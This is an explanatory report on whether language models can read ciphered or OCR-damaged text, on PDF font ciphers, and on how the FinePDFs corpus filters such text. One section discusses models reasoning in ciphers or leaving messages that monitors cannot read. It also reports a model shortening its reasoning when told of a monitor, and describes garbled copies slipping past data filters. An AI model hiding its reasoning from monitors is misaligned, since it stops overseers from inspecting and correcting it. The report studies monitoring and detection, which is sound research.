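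By 2026, some models made almost no mistakes on shifted words. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 25 words at each of the 25 shifts and allowed the models to reason step by step. Accuracy ranged from zero for Mistral Nemo 12B to 98.4% for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-4o scored 79.5%. When a model decodes nearly every word, we can't tell from its accuracy which shifts were common in its training data, so a test for exposure has to prevent the model from reasoning in writing.

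Such a test also has to separate reading from writing, because a model that can't write in a cipher might still be able to read it. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models could not write legible rot-13 on request, even to answer a question about the capital of Hawaii, but Claude 3.5 Haiku could.

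### English in Byzantine musical notation

Two informal studies in March 2025 complicated the link between single-pass decoding and exposure. Erziev (2025), in *À la recherche du sens perdu*, showed that several models could read English with its letters replaced by obscure Unicode characters, such as Byzantine musical symbols. *Embers of Autoregression* suggests they would fail, since hardly anyone writes English this way.

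Erziev encoded the instruction "say abracadabra" in up to 4,342 ways, each of which moved the basic Latin characters to a different part of Unicode. Models received each version once on its own and once after the plain English word "decipher". A reply counted as a success if it contained a word within three single-letter edits of "abracadabra".

| Model | Encodings tested | Read unaided | Read after "decipher" |
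|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,342 | 301 | 1,299 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4,342 | 177 | 277 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4,342 | 90 | 449 |
| GPT-4o | 1,416 | 14 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4,342 | 0 | 0 |

The Claude 3.7 test had extended thinking switched off, but the model could still write up to 200 tokens, enough to do some working in its reply. The choice of word may also have helped, because "abracadabra" has such a distinctive pattern of repeated letters that a model might recognize it without decoding the rest. These results show that models can make sense of the encodings, but not that they always do so in a single pass.

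*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025), a post on fi-le.net, applied a stricter test. Its author added a fixed number, the offset, to the code point of every character in a message, then prompted the model to reply with only the decoded message. The prompt included neither the offset nor an example. The test used six messages for each offset.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could work out small offsets and apply them in a direct answer. Its success rate fell as the offset moved further from zero, as one would expect if large offsets are rare in training data. But at an offset of 118,784, which turns Latin letters into Byzantine musical symbols, it decoded the text nearly perfectly.

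The post looks for an explanation in the way tokenizers handle these symbols. It uses o200k, a tokenizer that OpenAI has published, because Claude's isn't public. Each letter becomes one musical symbol, which UTF-8 stores as four bytes and o200k usually cuts into three tokens:

| Letter | Code point | After adding 118,784 | UTF-8 bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 97 | 118,881 | 240, 157, 129, 161 | 43120, 223, 94 |
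| b | 98 | 118,882 | 240, 157, 129, 162 | 43120, 223, 95 |
| c | 99 | 118,883 | 240, 157, 129, 163 | 43120, 223, 96 |

The first two tokens are the same for every lower-case letter, so the model can ignore them. The third changes with the letter, and its number rises by one each time. The exception is m, whose last byte has a token number outside the sequence. (The post's formula leaves a gap in the numbers at m. The letters after m should in fact be one lower than it gives, because the post itself counts only 94 tokens for the 95 bytes from 161 to 255.)

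This makes the text much simpler for a model than it looks to a person, but it doesn't explain how the model learned to read it. The model never does arithmetic on token numbers, so their consecutive order is only a hint, as the post's author acknowledges. The model must have learned somewhere that byte 161 can stand for a, byte 162 for b, and so on. The author was willing to believe that such text was common in training data but couldn't think of a source.

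A neat sequence of tokens is also not enough by itself. Adding 118,785 instead still gives consecutive last bytes, but the post reports that offsets one or two larger than the original don't work, although GPT-4o kept some ability at one larger. Daniel Paleka, a reader of the post, noted that with the original offset the last byte is always 64 more than the letter's code point. ASCII also defines many of its control characters by subtracting 64 from a capital letter's code, so the model might treat the first two tokens as something like a control key.

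A simpler possibility is that models might have learned to match last bytes to letters from characters in ordinary text, and applied this to the musical symbols. In UTF-8, the last byte of a multi-byte character stores the six lowest binary digits of its code point. Adding 118,784, a multiple of 64, leaves those digits unchanged, so the last byte still identifies the letter. The last byte also identifies the letter in the wide capitals A to Z of Chinese and Japanese typography and in the invisible letters inside the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales. Both sets end in bytes 161 to 186, the same range that the musical symbols use for a to z. This explanation is an inference from the bytes and would need testing.

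Erziev's results fit fairly well with the idea that models identify a letter from the last byte of its encoding. All 4,342 encodings keep the lowest digits of the letter's code in that byte. When Erziev moved the code to the other end of the character, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read only 0.9% of the two-byte and three-byte versions, whereas it had read 8.3% of the three-byte encodings unaided in the main test. But the earlier bytes must matter too, because the models should have read far more of the main set if only the last byte mattered.

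Erziev offers a related explanation as speculation. Models can read words with a filler after each letter, such as "a!b!r!a!", so they may have a general mechanism that discards repeated tokens and looks for a substitution cipher in what remains. The post likewise suggests that the decoding may reuse circuits from other tasks, since it works in several model families.

If either explanation is right, a model can read an encoding that was not in its training data, provided the encoding resembles something that was. Single-pass decoding is then evidence that the model was trained on something relevant, but not necessarily on the same kind of damaged text.

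The ability has limits, because an arbitrary substitution table has no such regularity to exploit. In *Rashid*, researchers enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French with unknown tables and asked a model to identify the original language, and it consistently guessed English. *Rashid* considers it extremely unlikely that the model silently deciphered such text. PDFs whose fonts give each document its own key are closer to this case than to the Byzantine symbols.

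### Words cut into unfamiliar pieces

Shifting the letters also makes a tokenizer split words into pieces that are rare in training data. With GPT-4's tokenizer, text in a Caesar cipher takes about 2.5 times as many tokens as the original, according to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025). This splitting could make the text unreadable to a model even if the shift itself were easy to reverse.

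In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng et al. (2025) tested fragmentation without changing any letters. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in only one way, but its vocabulary allows many others. For example, "young" might normally be a single token, but it can also be split into "y" and "oung", or into five separate letters. The models had never trained on these alternative splits.

*Broken Tokens?* reports that, across 20 benchmarks, models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their original performance when the text was split into tokens at random, and up to 90.8% when every character was its own token. Stronger models tended to be more robust. Models evidently store a good deal of information about how tokens are spelled, and can reassemble a word from pieces they have rarely or never seen in that combination.

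The number of pieces is therefore probably not the main obstacle to reading shifted PDF text. "WKH" is harder to read than "t", "h", "e" because the letters are wrong, so the model also has to map each piece to different letters.

Zheng et al. found that models both before and after instruction training extracted the meaning and treated the odd tokens as misspellings. But the base models, which had learned only to continue text, imitated the supposed mistakes until their output became nonsense, while the instruction-trained models continued in fluent English. This matters for any test of pretraining because a base model is trained to continue in the same style, so it may answer shifted text with more shifted text even when it has understood it.

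### Looking for the decoder inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. A neuron that responded to garbled text and helped turn it into English would be strong evidence that the model had learned to decode such text.

The nearest thing to a systematic search concerns typing errors. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, in this case "cygnet". They then inserted random letters or digits, giving "a youneg s5wan". Since a typo also changes how the tokenizer cuts a word, they made a third version with correct spelling but the same number of tokens as the misspelled one. Each neuron received a score:

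score = activity with typos − max(activity with clean text, activity with re-cut text)

A high score means the neuron responds to the wrong letters, not just to the unusual tokens. Tsuji and colleagues called the top-scoring 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons". In all the models, many were in the middle layers, which combine information from across the sentence. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers.

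The researchers then switched off the typo neurons in Gemma 2. They tested only words that the intact model had identified correctly from clean definitions, so the intact model's score on clean definitions was 100%.

| Model | Clean text, before and after | Text with typos, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% → 84% | 86% → 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% → 93% | 93% → 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 96% | 95% → 91% |

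Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered performance by at most two points, so the typo neurons do matter. But switching off the typo neurons hurt performance on clean text at least as much as on misspelled text. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons also handle grammar and word structure in general. A model may correct a misspelled word with much of the same machinery it uses for a normal one.

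Misread letters in scanned books resemble these typos, so models may handle them similarly. But typos are a poor guide to how models handle mojibake or shifted fonts, because in those the same substitution recurs throughout a passage.

Nobody appears to have published a dedicated study of internal features for mojibake or OCR errors, but there are a few hints that models have such features. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features inside language models, covers Pythia-70M, a very small model trained on The Pile. One of the 32,768 features it lists for the first layer is labelled "special characters or symbols often associated with text encoding errors". The next token this feature suppresses most strongly is the pair of bytes that ends the replacement character, �, which is at least consistent with the label. A second Neuronpedia entry for the same layer also mentions encoding errors.

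Both labels came from another language model, GPT-4o mini. Neuronpedia gives no accuracy score for the first label and lists no text that activates its feature. Even an accurate label would show only that the model reacts to damaged characters, and recognizing garbled text is much easier than restoring it.

### A test for the PDF offset

None of these experiments set out to test the font cipher in PDFs, which lowers each code point by 29. This cipher turns lower-case letters into the same capitals as a Caesar shift of three places. Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate the Caesar cipher with FDW for CAT, and "cat" also becomes FDW in a damaged PDF. GPT-4 could have learned the three-place shift from any lesson on ciphers, so its score of 76% on that shift is not evidence that it learned from damaged PDFs.

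Neighbouring offsets help to separate the two sources. The table gives "The cat" without its space.

| Amount subtracted | Shift of lower-case letters | "The cat" | Likely sources in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 place | 5IFDBU | Lessons on ciphers, for the letters |
| 30 | 2 places | 6JGECV | Some damaged PDFs |
| 29 | 3 places | 7KHFDW | Damaged PDFs, and lessons for the letters |
| 28 | 4 places | 8LIGEX | No common source known |

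The row for 30 is useful because damaged PDFs sometimes have this offset, which shifts letters by two places, and two-place shifts are rare elsewhere. GPT-4's accuracy at two places was only 2%, so it hadn't learned from any such PDFs in its training data how to decode ordinary sentences shifted this way. But the test kept normal capitals and spaces, so it might have missed an ability that works only on text that looks like it came from a damaged PDF.

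A test could also use the letters that the two ciphers treat differently, which are the capitals and x, y and z. In the PDF version, the surname Yaxley becomes `<D[OH\`. A model that had learned only Caesar's cipher would recover only "a" and "le" with certainty. But it could guess the last letter of "they" from context.

A reasonable experiment would go as follows:

1. Choose open models whose training data is searchable, such as OLMo. Count the shifted forms of common words at each offset, including WKH and DQG for 29, and separate damaged PDFs from cipher lessons.
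2. Write new sentences, some of them ordinary and some containing invented names with capitals and the letters x, y and z.
3. Encode them at 29 and at all the nearby offsets, once with normal spaces and once with the spaces deleted. Encode a further set with the ordinary Caesar cipher.
4. Ask for the plain text alone, and discard any reply that contains working. Give base models a few solved examples, so that the natural continuation is a translation.
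5. Score the share of correct letters as well as complete sentences, and report the names separately.

The examples in the fourth step may cue a mapping the model has already learned, but they also reveal part of the key. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, a single example raised GPT-4o's rate of exact Caesar decoding from 66% to 90%. Running the test both with and without examples would show how much they contribute.

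Formatting errors can also distort accuracy scores. When Chen and colleagues asked o3-mini to plan a strategy first, its accuracy at the highest reasoning setting dropped from 98.4% to 24.6%, largely because its answers were in the wrong format.

If a model decoded 29 much better than 28 but did no better on the PDF version than on the ordinary Caesar cipher, lessons on ciphers would be enough to explain the result. If it also turned `<` into Y and `\` into y in invented names, it would probably have learned from damaged PDFs or from computer text with the same offset. Similar accuracy at every offset would suggest a general ability to infer shifts, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed for small shifts. The Byzantine result is a reason to compare the tokens too, since one offset may be easier than another only because the tokenizer splits its text more regularly.

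Even a sharp peak at 29 would show only a correlation between a model's ability and its training data. To establish the cause, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the damaged PDFs and one without, and see whether the second lacked the peak.

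## Whether garbled text gives models a channel that people cannot read

If models can decode damaged text, two things could go wrong, one in the training data and one in what the models write.

Developers keep some material out of a corpus, such as duplicate pages, questions from tests they plan to give the model, and information that could help someone build a weapon. Filters for this material mostly look for particular words or strings, so they may miss a copy in which those strings are damaged. To affect what the model learns, the copy would also have to survive general cleaning, and the model would have to understand it well enough to use its content in plain English. Even then, it would make little difference if the corpus also contained the same content in readable form.

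Garbled output is a worry for models that reason in writing before they answer, because developers monitor this reasoning for signs of bad behavior. A model that had learned a cipher from damaged documents might reason in it, or use it to leave a message for another model, and a reader might see only noise. For this to happen, the model would have to be able to write the cipher as well as read it, and have some reason to use it instead of English. Whoever monitored the text would also have to fail to decode it.

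A model would have difficulty starting to use a new code, because writing in it is useless until the model can read it, and the model has no reason to learn to read it until someone writes in it. Pretraining on damaged documents could in principle remove this obstacle by teaching the model to read the code first.

### Reading a cipher and reasoning in it

Guo and colleagues (2025) had models solve math problems while reasoning in simple ciphers, such as rot-13 or a dot between every two letters. Reasoning in cipher gave better results than answering directly only when the cipher was very simple, even though the models could translate somewhat harder ciphers into English.

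Translating a cipher is easier than reasoning in it because the text is already complete, and the model only has to match it with English. To reason in cipher, a model has to work out the next step, encode it, and then build on the encoded version. It produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so encoding probably uses some of the computation it needs for reasoning. A model that can read Byzantine musical symbols in a single pass may therefore be unable to reason in them.

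Guo and colleagues treat their results as some evidence that models won't easily learn to reason in codes that are very uncommon in pretraining data. They don't rule out that another code would suit models better than the ones they tried. Font-ciphered English is probably uncommon in most corpora, which makes it a poor candidate for a code that models could reason in.

### Reading the reasoning from inside the model

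Even if a model reasoned in cipher, its internal activity might reveal the English. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, published in December 2025, tested this on a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B that reasoned in rot-13 and answered in English.

The researchers asked the model 50 questions that each required two intermediate steps. One was about the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. They report that 72% of the final answers were correct. This figure is approximate because at least eight answers in the published key are wrong. For example, the key lists Ralph Bunche's birthplace as Georgia instead of Detroit, and Elizabeth Blackwell's as New York instead of Bristol, England. The errors don't affect the decoding results, which were scored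 against the model's own reasoning.

The decoding method is called the logit lens. A model passes a vector for each position in the text through a series of layers. After the last one, it multiplies the vector by a matrix *W*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this final step to the vector *h* from an earlier layer (leaving out a rescaling step):

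probabilities at layer *n* = softmax(*W h*ₙ)

The most probable token at a layer suggests which word the model is representing there, regardless of what it writes next. In the middle and later layers, this token was often the English for the rot-13 word the model was about to complete. The match was best around layer 58 of 80.

The researchers then tried to recover whole passages without using the key:

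1. At each position, take the most probable token at layer 58. Keep it only if its score passes a threshold, and drop repeated words.
2. Have a small language model rewrite the resulting list as a readable paragraph.
3. Have a larger model rate from 0 to 10 how closely the paragraph matches the true reasoning.

Layer 58 gave much better results than layer 40, and the threshold improved them further. The researchers describe the accuracy as substantial, but their examples show that the rewriting step can introduce errors. In one, the model correctly reasons that Hillary Clinton was Secretary of State in 2009 and was born in Illinois. The recovered words include her name, but the fragment "Cond" appears four times near the beginning. The rewritten paragraph therefore starts with Condoleezza Rice, Clinton's predecessor, serving under George W. Bush.

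The fragment may be noise. But Rice was in office until January 2009, so the model may also have considered her without writing her name. In that case, the logit lens would have revealed something absent from even a perfect translation of the cipher.

This model was a favorable test case because the researchers had made only limited changes to it, based on English reasoning from the original model, so its middle layers could still represent English. They warn that a code that emerged from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could be more complex and might not map easily onto English. The method might also work on a font cipher, since that maps onto English letter by letter. K and colleagues' experiments with Fake-English suggest the same, because their model represented the shifted text almost the same way as the original.

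### What developers report about 2026 models

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains why people can read a model's written reasoning. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text that people wrote, so it helps the model to use words with their ordinary meanings. The same should apply to damaged text, although the paper doesn't discuss it. WKH stands for "the" in a broken PDF because someone typed "the", so a model that learned to use WKH would learn a meaning that people can look up. The paper also warns that much more reinforcement learning could make written reasoning harder to interpret.

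The reasoning of some recent models is harder to follow. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control how they reasoned, even when they knew they were being monitored. In September, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site Forkast reports that Sol scored 16.1% and Astra 60.9% for control over their written reasoning. It also reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model repeat internal computations without writing anything down. According to the system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Anthropic describes the reasoning of its model Mythos 5 as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models.

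Even without a cipher, a model's reasoning is harder to monitor when the model writes short notes or dense prose, or does some steps without writing them down. Encoding a step adds little concealment if the model can leave it unwritten. At least one Anthropic system card has a section on ruling out encoded content in a model's reasoning, but there appears to be no published test specifically for codes learned from damaged documents.

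### Damaged copies that matching programs miss

There is more direct evidence that damage to scanned text can defeat data filters. Programs that remove duplicates usually compare n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested such programs on scanned 20th-century American newspapers. Local papers often printed the same news agency story at about the same time, so research assistants could find nearly all the copies by hand.

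Of the pairs of articles that came from the same original, 19% had no 10-gram in common and 31% had no 15-gram in common. Editors had shortened some of the articles, so OCR errors explain only part of this. Silcock and colleagues scored each method on how well it grouped the copies, with 100 for perfect agreement with the human grouping and 0 for chance:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hashing (comparing short fingerprints of the text) | 73.7 |
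| N-gram overlap | 75.0 |
| Comparing vectors from a language model | 91.5 |
| The same, with a second model checking close matches | 93.7 |

The third method processed 10 million articles in under 12 hours on one graphics processor, so it would be practical for a developer to use on a large collection.

A page in cipher would be much harder to match to its original than a bad scan would. To find repeated pages in the Harvard books, Lowry-Duda and colleagues reduced each page to 128 bits so that similar pages get similar bits. They treated two pages as duplicates if at most 6 bits differed, which allows for small differences between scans of the same page. A page and its shifted copy share almost no letter sequences, so they should differ in about 64 bits, as two unrelated pages would.

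Developers use similar matching to remove test questions, since a model that has trained on them may get a misleadingly high score. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a corpus in 36 languages, searches for sequences of 8 to 13 words from each test. Suppose a program needs 13 correct words in a row to find a match, and a scanned page contains a 40-word question of five-letter words. If OCR gets 2% of letters wrong at random, the question has about an 81% chance of containing such a sequence. At 5%, the chance is only 24%, although more than three quarters of the words are correct and a model could probably understand the question.

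Nobody appears to have tested whether models learn test answers from garbled copies. The closest evidence comes from translation, which also changes the words but keeps the content. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, showed that training on translated test questions raised models' scores and evaded existing detection methods. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four existing models further, with and without Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then gave the models the test in English:

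| Model | Without the Arabic questions | With all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Guessing would give 25%, so Gemma's result means little. Abbas and colleagues also applied a standard check that looks for text a model predicts with unusual confidence, but the check did no better than chance on the English questions.

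This shows that a model can benefit from a copy that English-only checks miss. But models probably read Arabic, which has a large literature, far better than font-ciphered English. The Arabic questions were also concentrated in training after pretraining, whereas damaged copies would be scattered through an enormous corpus.

Ordinary rewording can also defeat these filters. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that posed the same problem as a test question in a different form. No standard method removed more than 6.5% of the items found. Garbled copies are therefore probably a small part of the contamination that filters miss.

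### What the general cleaning lets through

Many damaged documents never reach a model because developers also filter for language and quality. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) filters for English using a classifier with a threshold of 0.65. A page written entirely in font cipher would probably fail, but a readable paper with a few ciphered headings would probably pass. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) describes a pipeline for scientific text that removes documents if more than 50% of their characters are garbled, so a book could remain even if nearly half of it were unreadable. These are inferences from the filtering rules, since neither paper reports a test with ciphered pages.

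*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes more detailed checks on OCR output. Its pipeline discards documents when the OCR model's confidence suggests that the transcription is broadly unreliable. It also measures how much the text can be compressed, because OCR models sometimes get stuck repeating the same text, and repetitive text compresses very well. The compression check wouldn't expose a substitution cipher, because the enciphered text keeps the original's repetitions and compresses about as well as the original.

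A filter for dangerous content may be easier to evade, because it normally keeps a document unless it detects such content. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removed text on biology that could be misused. The filter first searched for terms on a list, and kept about 92% of the pretraining documents without further review because they contained too few of those terms. A thoroughly garbled document would probably be among those kept, though O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this.

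Their results suggest that any garbled text that got through the filter had little effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and those trained on filtered data scored poorly on questions about the removed topics. A larger model trained on much more text could learn more from the same documents, so the result may not hold for today's leading models.

### How much of this people could read

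The studies of scans and translations support those who see a real gap in inspection, because a model can learn from text that a matching program fails to recognize. The argument against a hidden channel is that regular damage is easy to reverse once someone notices it, and *GlotCC* shows that detecting damage can take little effort. Its developers taught a language identifier to recognize mojibake using examples they found by searching Google for strings such as "áàãà". For lost characters, they put replacement characters into clean text at random. A developer worried about font ciphers could add 29 to every character code in a suspicious document and run the usual filters again.

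Both sides are partly right, but about different kinds of damage. A key that many documents share is the easiest for a model to learn, but also the easiest for people to find. A key used in only one document is hard for both, though a model may still work out part of it. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) disguised tasks with substitution ciphers and found that models did better when the substitution was reversible, which suggests that they had worked out part of the key from the prompt. The advantage was consistent across six models and four datasets, but small.

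Lightly misread scans are therefore the kind of damaged text most likely to get past a filter and still teach a model something. People can read them without a key, but no one can read a whole corpus, and many of the programs that developers use instead depend on exact matches.

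## How FinePDFs sorted three trillion tokens of PDF text

Hugging Face built FinePDFs, a corpus of about 476 million documents and three trillion tokens, from the PDFs in Common Crawl. To keep damaged text out, it had to decide for each of more than a billion files whether to trust the stored text, read the page images instead or discard the document. It trained small models to test many of these choices.

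*FinePDFs*, Hugging Face's blog post about the project, is dated 6 January 2025. This must be a mistake, because the post reports tests from May 2025 and cites a paper from December 2025. It probably appeared in January 2026. The corpus came out before the post, which mentions that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has since released its own PDF corpus for Olmo 3.

### Getting the whole file

PDFs make up only about 0.6% of Common Crawl, but they tend to be long, dense documents. Their files are also large, and until 2025 Common Crawl cut off any file longer than one megabyte. In one crawl from early 2023, this truncated about 2% of ordinary web pages and 25.6% of PDFs. A PDF normally keeps the index to its contents at the end of the file, so a truncated copy may be unreadable.

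Hugging Face therefore downloaded the truncated files again from their original addresses. Common Crawl's index has flagged truncated files only since November 2019. For older crawls, the team assumed any file of exactly one megabyte was incomplete, so it missed files that a broken connection had cut short. Of 303 million addresses, 162 million still returned a file, and 137 million of these were PDFs.

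The table follows the files through the rest of the process. After text extraction, it counts only English documents.

| Stage | Files |
|---|---|
| Complete PDFs in Common Crawl | 1.33 billion |
| Truncated PDFs recovered | 137 million |
| Left after removing identical and corrupt files | 1.29 billion |
| Sent to OCR | 369 million |
| Text extracted, with or without OCR | 1.23 billion |
| Identified as English | 583 million |
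| Left after removing exact duplicates | 364 million |
| Left after a spam filter | 313 million |
| Left after removing near duplicates | 207 million |

### Deciding which files need OCR

Hugging Face's early checks suggested that a vision-language model reading the page images would give the best text, but running one on every file would have taken too much compute. The model Hugging Face chose read 5.17 pages per second on an H100, a powerful graphics processor. If the files averaged 12.9 pages, as in an earlier PDF corpus, one H100 would need about 100 years to read all 1.29 billion files and about 29 years to read the 369 million that Hugging Face sent to OCR.

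The team labelled 1,620 PDFs by whether they needed OCR, to build a program that could pick out the ones that did. Of the 1,388 files that Common Crawl had stored whole, 144 (10%) needed OCR, compared with 83 (36%) of the 232 it had truncated, presumably because scans make large files, which are more likely to be truncated.

The team tried three simple detection methods, was unsatisfied with them, and then trained a classifier with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The classifier summarizes features of eight random pages from each PDF and adds some features of the whole document. Sampling keeps the check fast, but it can miss a scanned section. If 10 pages of a 200-page report are scans, the sample will miss all of them about 66% of the time.

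The team measured the classifier with F1, a score that combines two others. Recall is the share of files needing OCR that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of files it selects that really need OCR:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A program that sent every labelled file to OCR would have perfect recall but only 14% precision, giving it an F1 of 0.25.

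Hugging Face's classifier had an F1 score of 0.71 at identifying files that needed OCR, compared with 0.67 for the method in MinerU, an existing extraction tool. The difference could be due to only a few files, because the test used a fifth of the labelled files, and only about 45 of those would have needed OCR. Finding 32 of them with 13 false alarms gives 0.71, and finding 30 with 15 false alarms gives 0.67. The gain in speed is clearer, at 7.8 files per second instead of 5.1.

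F1 weights the two kinds of mistake equally, but they have different consequences. If the classifier misses a scan, the extractor finds either no text or whatever an old OCR program left there, so the corpus loses the document or takes in that program's errors. If the classifier sends a good file to OCR, Hugging Face wastes computing, and a sound text layer is replaced with the output of a model that sometimes misreads text or adds text that isn't on the page. OCR also failed completely on 14% of the files sent to it, compared with 1% for ordinary extraction.

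Hugging Face set the classifier to favor recall as far as its budget allowed, and the final counts suggest that it did so strongly. Across the full collection, the labelled shares of 10% and 36% imply that about 13% of files needed OCR, but 29% received it. If the labelled files were representative, more than half of the files sent to OCR already had usable text.

### The rules in CCpdf

The earlier corpus was CCpdf, with 1.1 million PDFs in 11 languages from a single crawl. Turski, Stanisławek and colleagues (2023), in *CCpdf*, skipped OCR only if a file met three conditions:

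1. It has more than 100 characters of visible text.
2. It has no hidden text.
3. It has no images.

The ban on hidden text sends scans with an invisible OCR layer to fresh OCR, so old errors don't enter the corpus.

Turski and colleagues tested the rules on 967 files. The rules classified 219 files as not needing OCR, and 204 of them didn't, a precision of 93%. But 471 files in the sample didn't need OCR, so recall was only 43%, and the rules sent the other 267 to OCR unnecessarily. The F1 of 0.59 isn't comparable with Hugging Face's 0.71, because Turski and colleagues scored how well the rules detected files that do *not* need OCR. They also used a stricter standard, under which a normal digital document needs OCR if some of its text is in an image. About half of their sample needed OCR by that standard.

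CCpdf also shows how OCR can introduce systematic errors. Tesseract, the OCR program, works better when given a document's language, so Turski and colleagues guessed the language from the web address. As a result, Tesseract used its Arabic model on many English documents from .ar domains, which belong to Argentina. When a language identifier was run on the output, only 44% of the documents it labelled Arabic were in Arabic, compared with 100% among documents that Tesseract had read in the correct language.

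A PDF with a font cipher could pass CCpdf's rules, because it has plenty of visible text and need not contain hidden text or images. Hugging Face designed its classifier mainly to separate scans from files with extractable text, so the classifier may also have treated many ciphered files as extractable.

### Extracting and cleaning the text

For files that didn't need OCR, Hugging Face compared seven extraction tools by running each on the same documents and training small models on the output. Docling consistently ranked first. It uses a small vision model to find the blocks on a page, then fills them with the text stored in the file. Even after the team nearly halved its running time, Docling took 1.39 seconds per page, while the simplest tools took less than a hundredth of a second.

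For the other files, the team used RolmOCR, a vision-language model from the company Reducto. Reducto's *Introducing RolmOCR* (2025) presents it as an alternative to Ai2's olmOCR that is faster and uses less memory.

olmOCR receives the page image together with pieces of the PDF's stored text and their positions on the page, such as `[150x50]Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet,`. Poznanski, Dunkelberger and colleagues report in *olmOCR* that this hint significantly improves extraction. It could, for example, help the model read a blurred digit or an unusual name. RolmOCR needs no such information from the PDF, according to NeuralMetrics, which hosts a copy of the model. It therefore can't be misled by a broken font map or an old OCR error in the text layer, but it also can't use a good text layer to correct its own mistakes. olmOCR's makers could easily test how it handles a hint in font cipher, which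 would contradict the image.

The team removed page numbers from the extracted text, along with any header or footer that recurred on enough pages. It also found that charts left behind loose letters and axis labels, and filtered out picture text with a low share of letters. It then ran ftfy to repair mojibake. Some files had a sequence of tabs, carriage returns and non-breaking spaces in place of ordinary spaces. The team couldn't find the cause and asked readers for ideas.

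Next came language identification. The identifier had trouble with tables and pages full of symbols, so the team set these aside temporarily and averaged the results for the remaining pages. To decide how confident the identifier had to be, it asked another language model, Gemma 3 27B, to check 20,000 samples per language. It then chose the threshold with the best score on a general version of F1:

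Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1. Hugging Face used β = 0.1, which makes precision count far more than recall. It also required at least 90% precision but only 10% recall. The high precision guards against the mislabeled text that Caswell and colleagues found in the corpora of small languages, but the low recall means that a small language could lose up to nine tenths of its documents.

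A document that failed the threshold for its most likely language could still pass the threshold for its next most likely one. When the team found no suitable threshold for a language, it put that language's documents under an "unknown" label. That part of the corpus is still available to download and probably contains some garbled text.

### Why bad scans survive duplicate removal

Hugging Face removed exact duplicates first because this was cheap. It looked for near duplicates only at the end, using a method called MinHash. MinHash estimates *s*, the number of short word sequences that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. FinePDFs uses 32 groups of 10 fingerprints per document and treats two documents as near duplicates if all 10 fingerprints match in at least one group. The chance of this is

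1 − (1 − *s*¹⁰)³²

Suppose the sequences are five words long, and the corpus has two scans of the same report with errors in different places. If OCR misread 1% of the words in each scan, *s* is about 0.83 and the method finds the pair 99% of the time. If it misread 5%, *s* falls to 0.43 and the method finds the pair less than 1% of the time. The cleaning step would therefore reduce ten copies of a report to one if they had few errors, but might keep all ten if they had many. This would give misread text more weight in the corpus than it had on the web.

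### A filter that removed two thirds of the documents

Hugging Face also tried to filter out badly extracted text directly. It wrote instructions for a large language model, Qwen3 235B, to score samples from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the text looks like |
|---|---|
| 0 | Garbled characters anywhere, such as `7*/3./ +*/ 6- 4603`, even if 90% of the text is readable |
| 1 | No garbled characters, but serious faults such as unreadable equations or broken tables |
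| 2 | Only minor faults, such as stray spaces inside words |
| 3 | Clean text |

The FinePDFs team used Qwen3 to score about 300,000 samples, then trained a much smaller model to imitate those scores. The smaller model's scores can fall between whole numbers, so the team could set a cutoff of 2.5, which keeps only text close to the top score.

Filtering by extraction score removed 64.2% of the English documents. Hugging Face trained a model with 1.67 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens of the remaining text, and it performed almost the same as one trained on unfiltered text. A different filter, which selected text suitable for teaching schoolchildren, removed 93.5% of the documents and clearly improved performance. Hugging Face left the extraction score out of the final pipeline.

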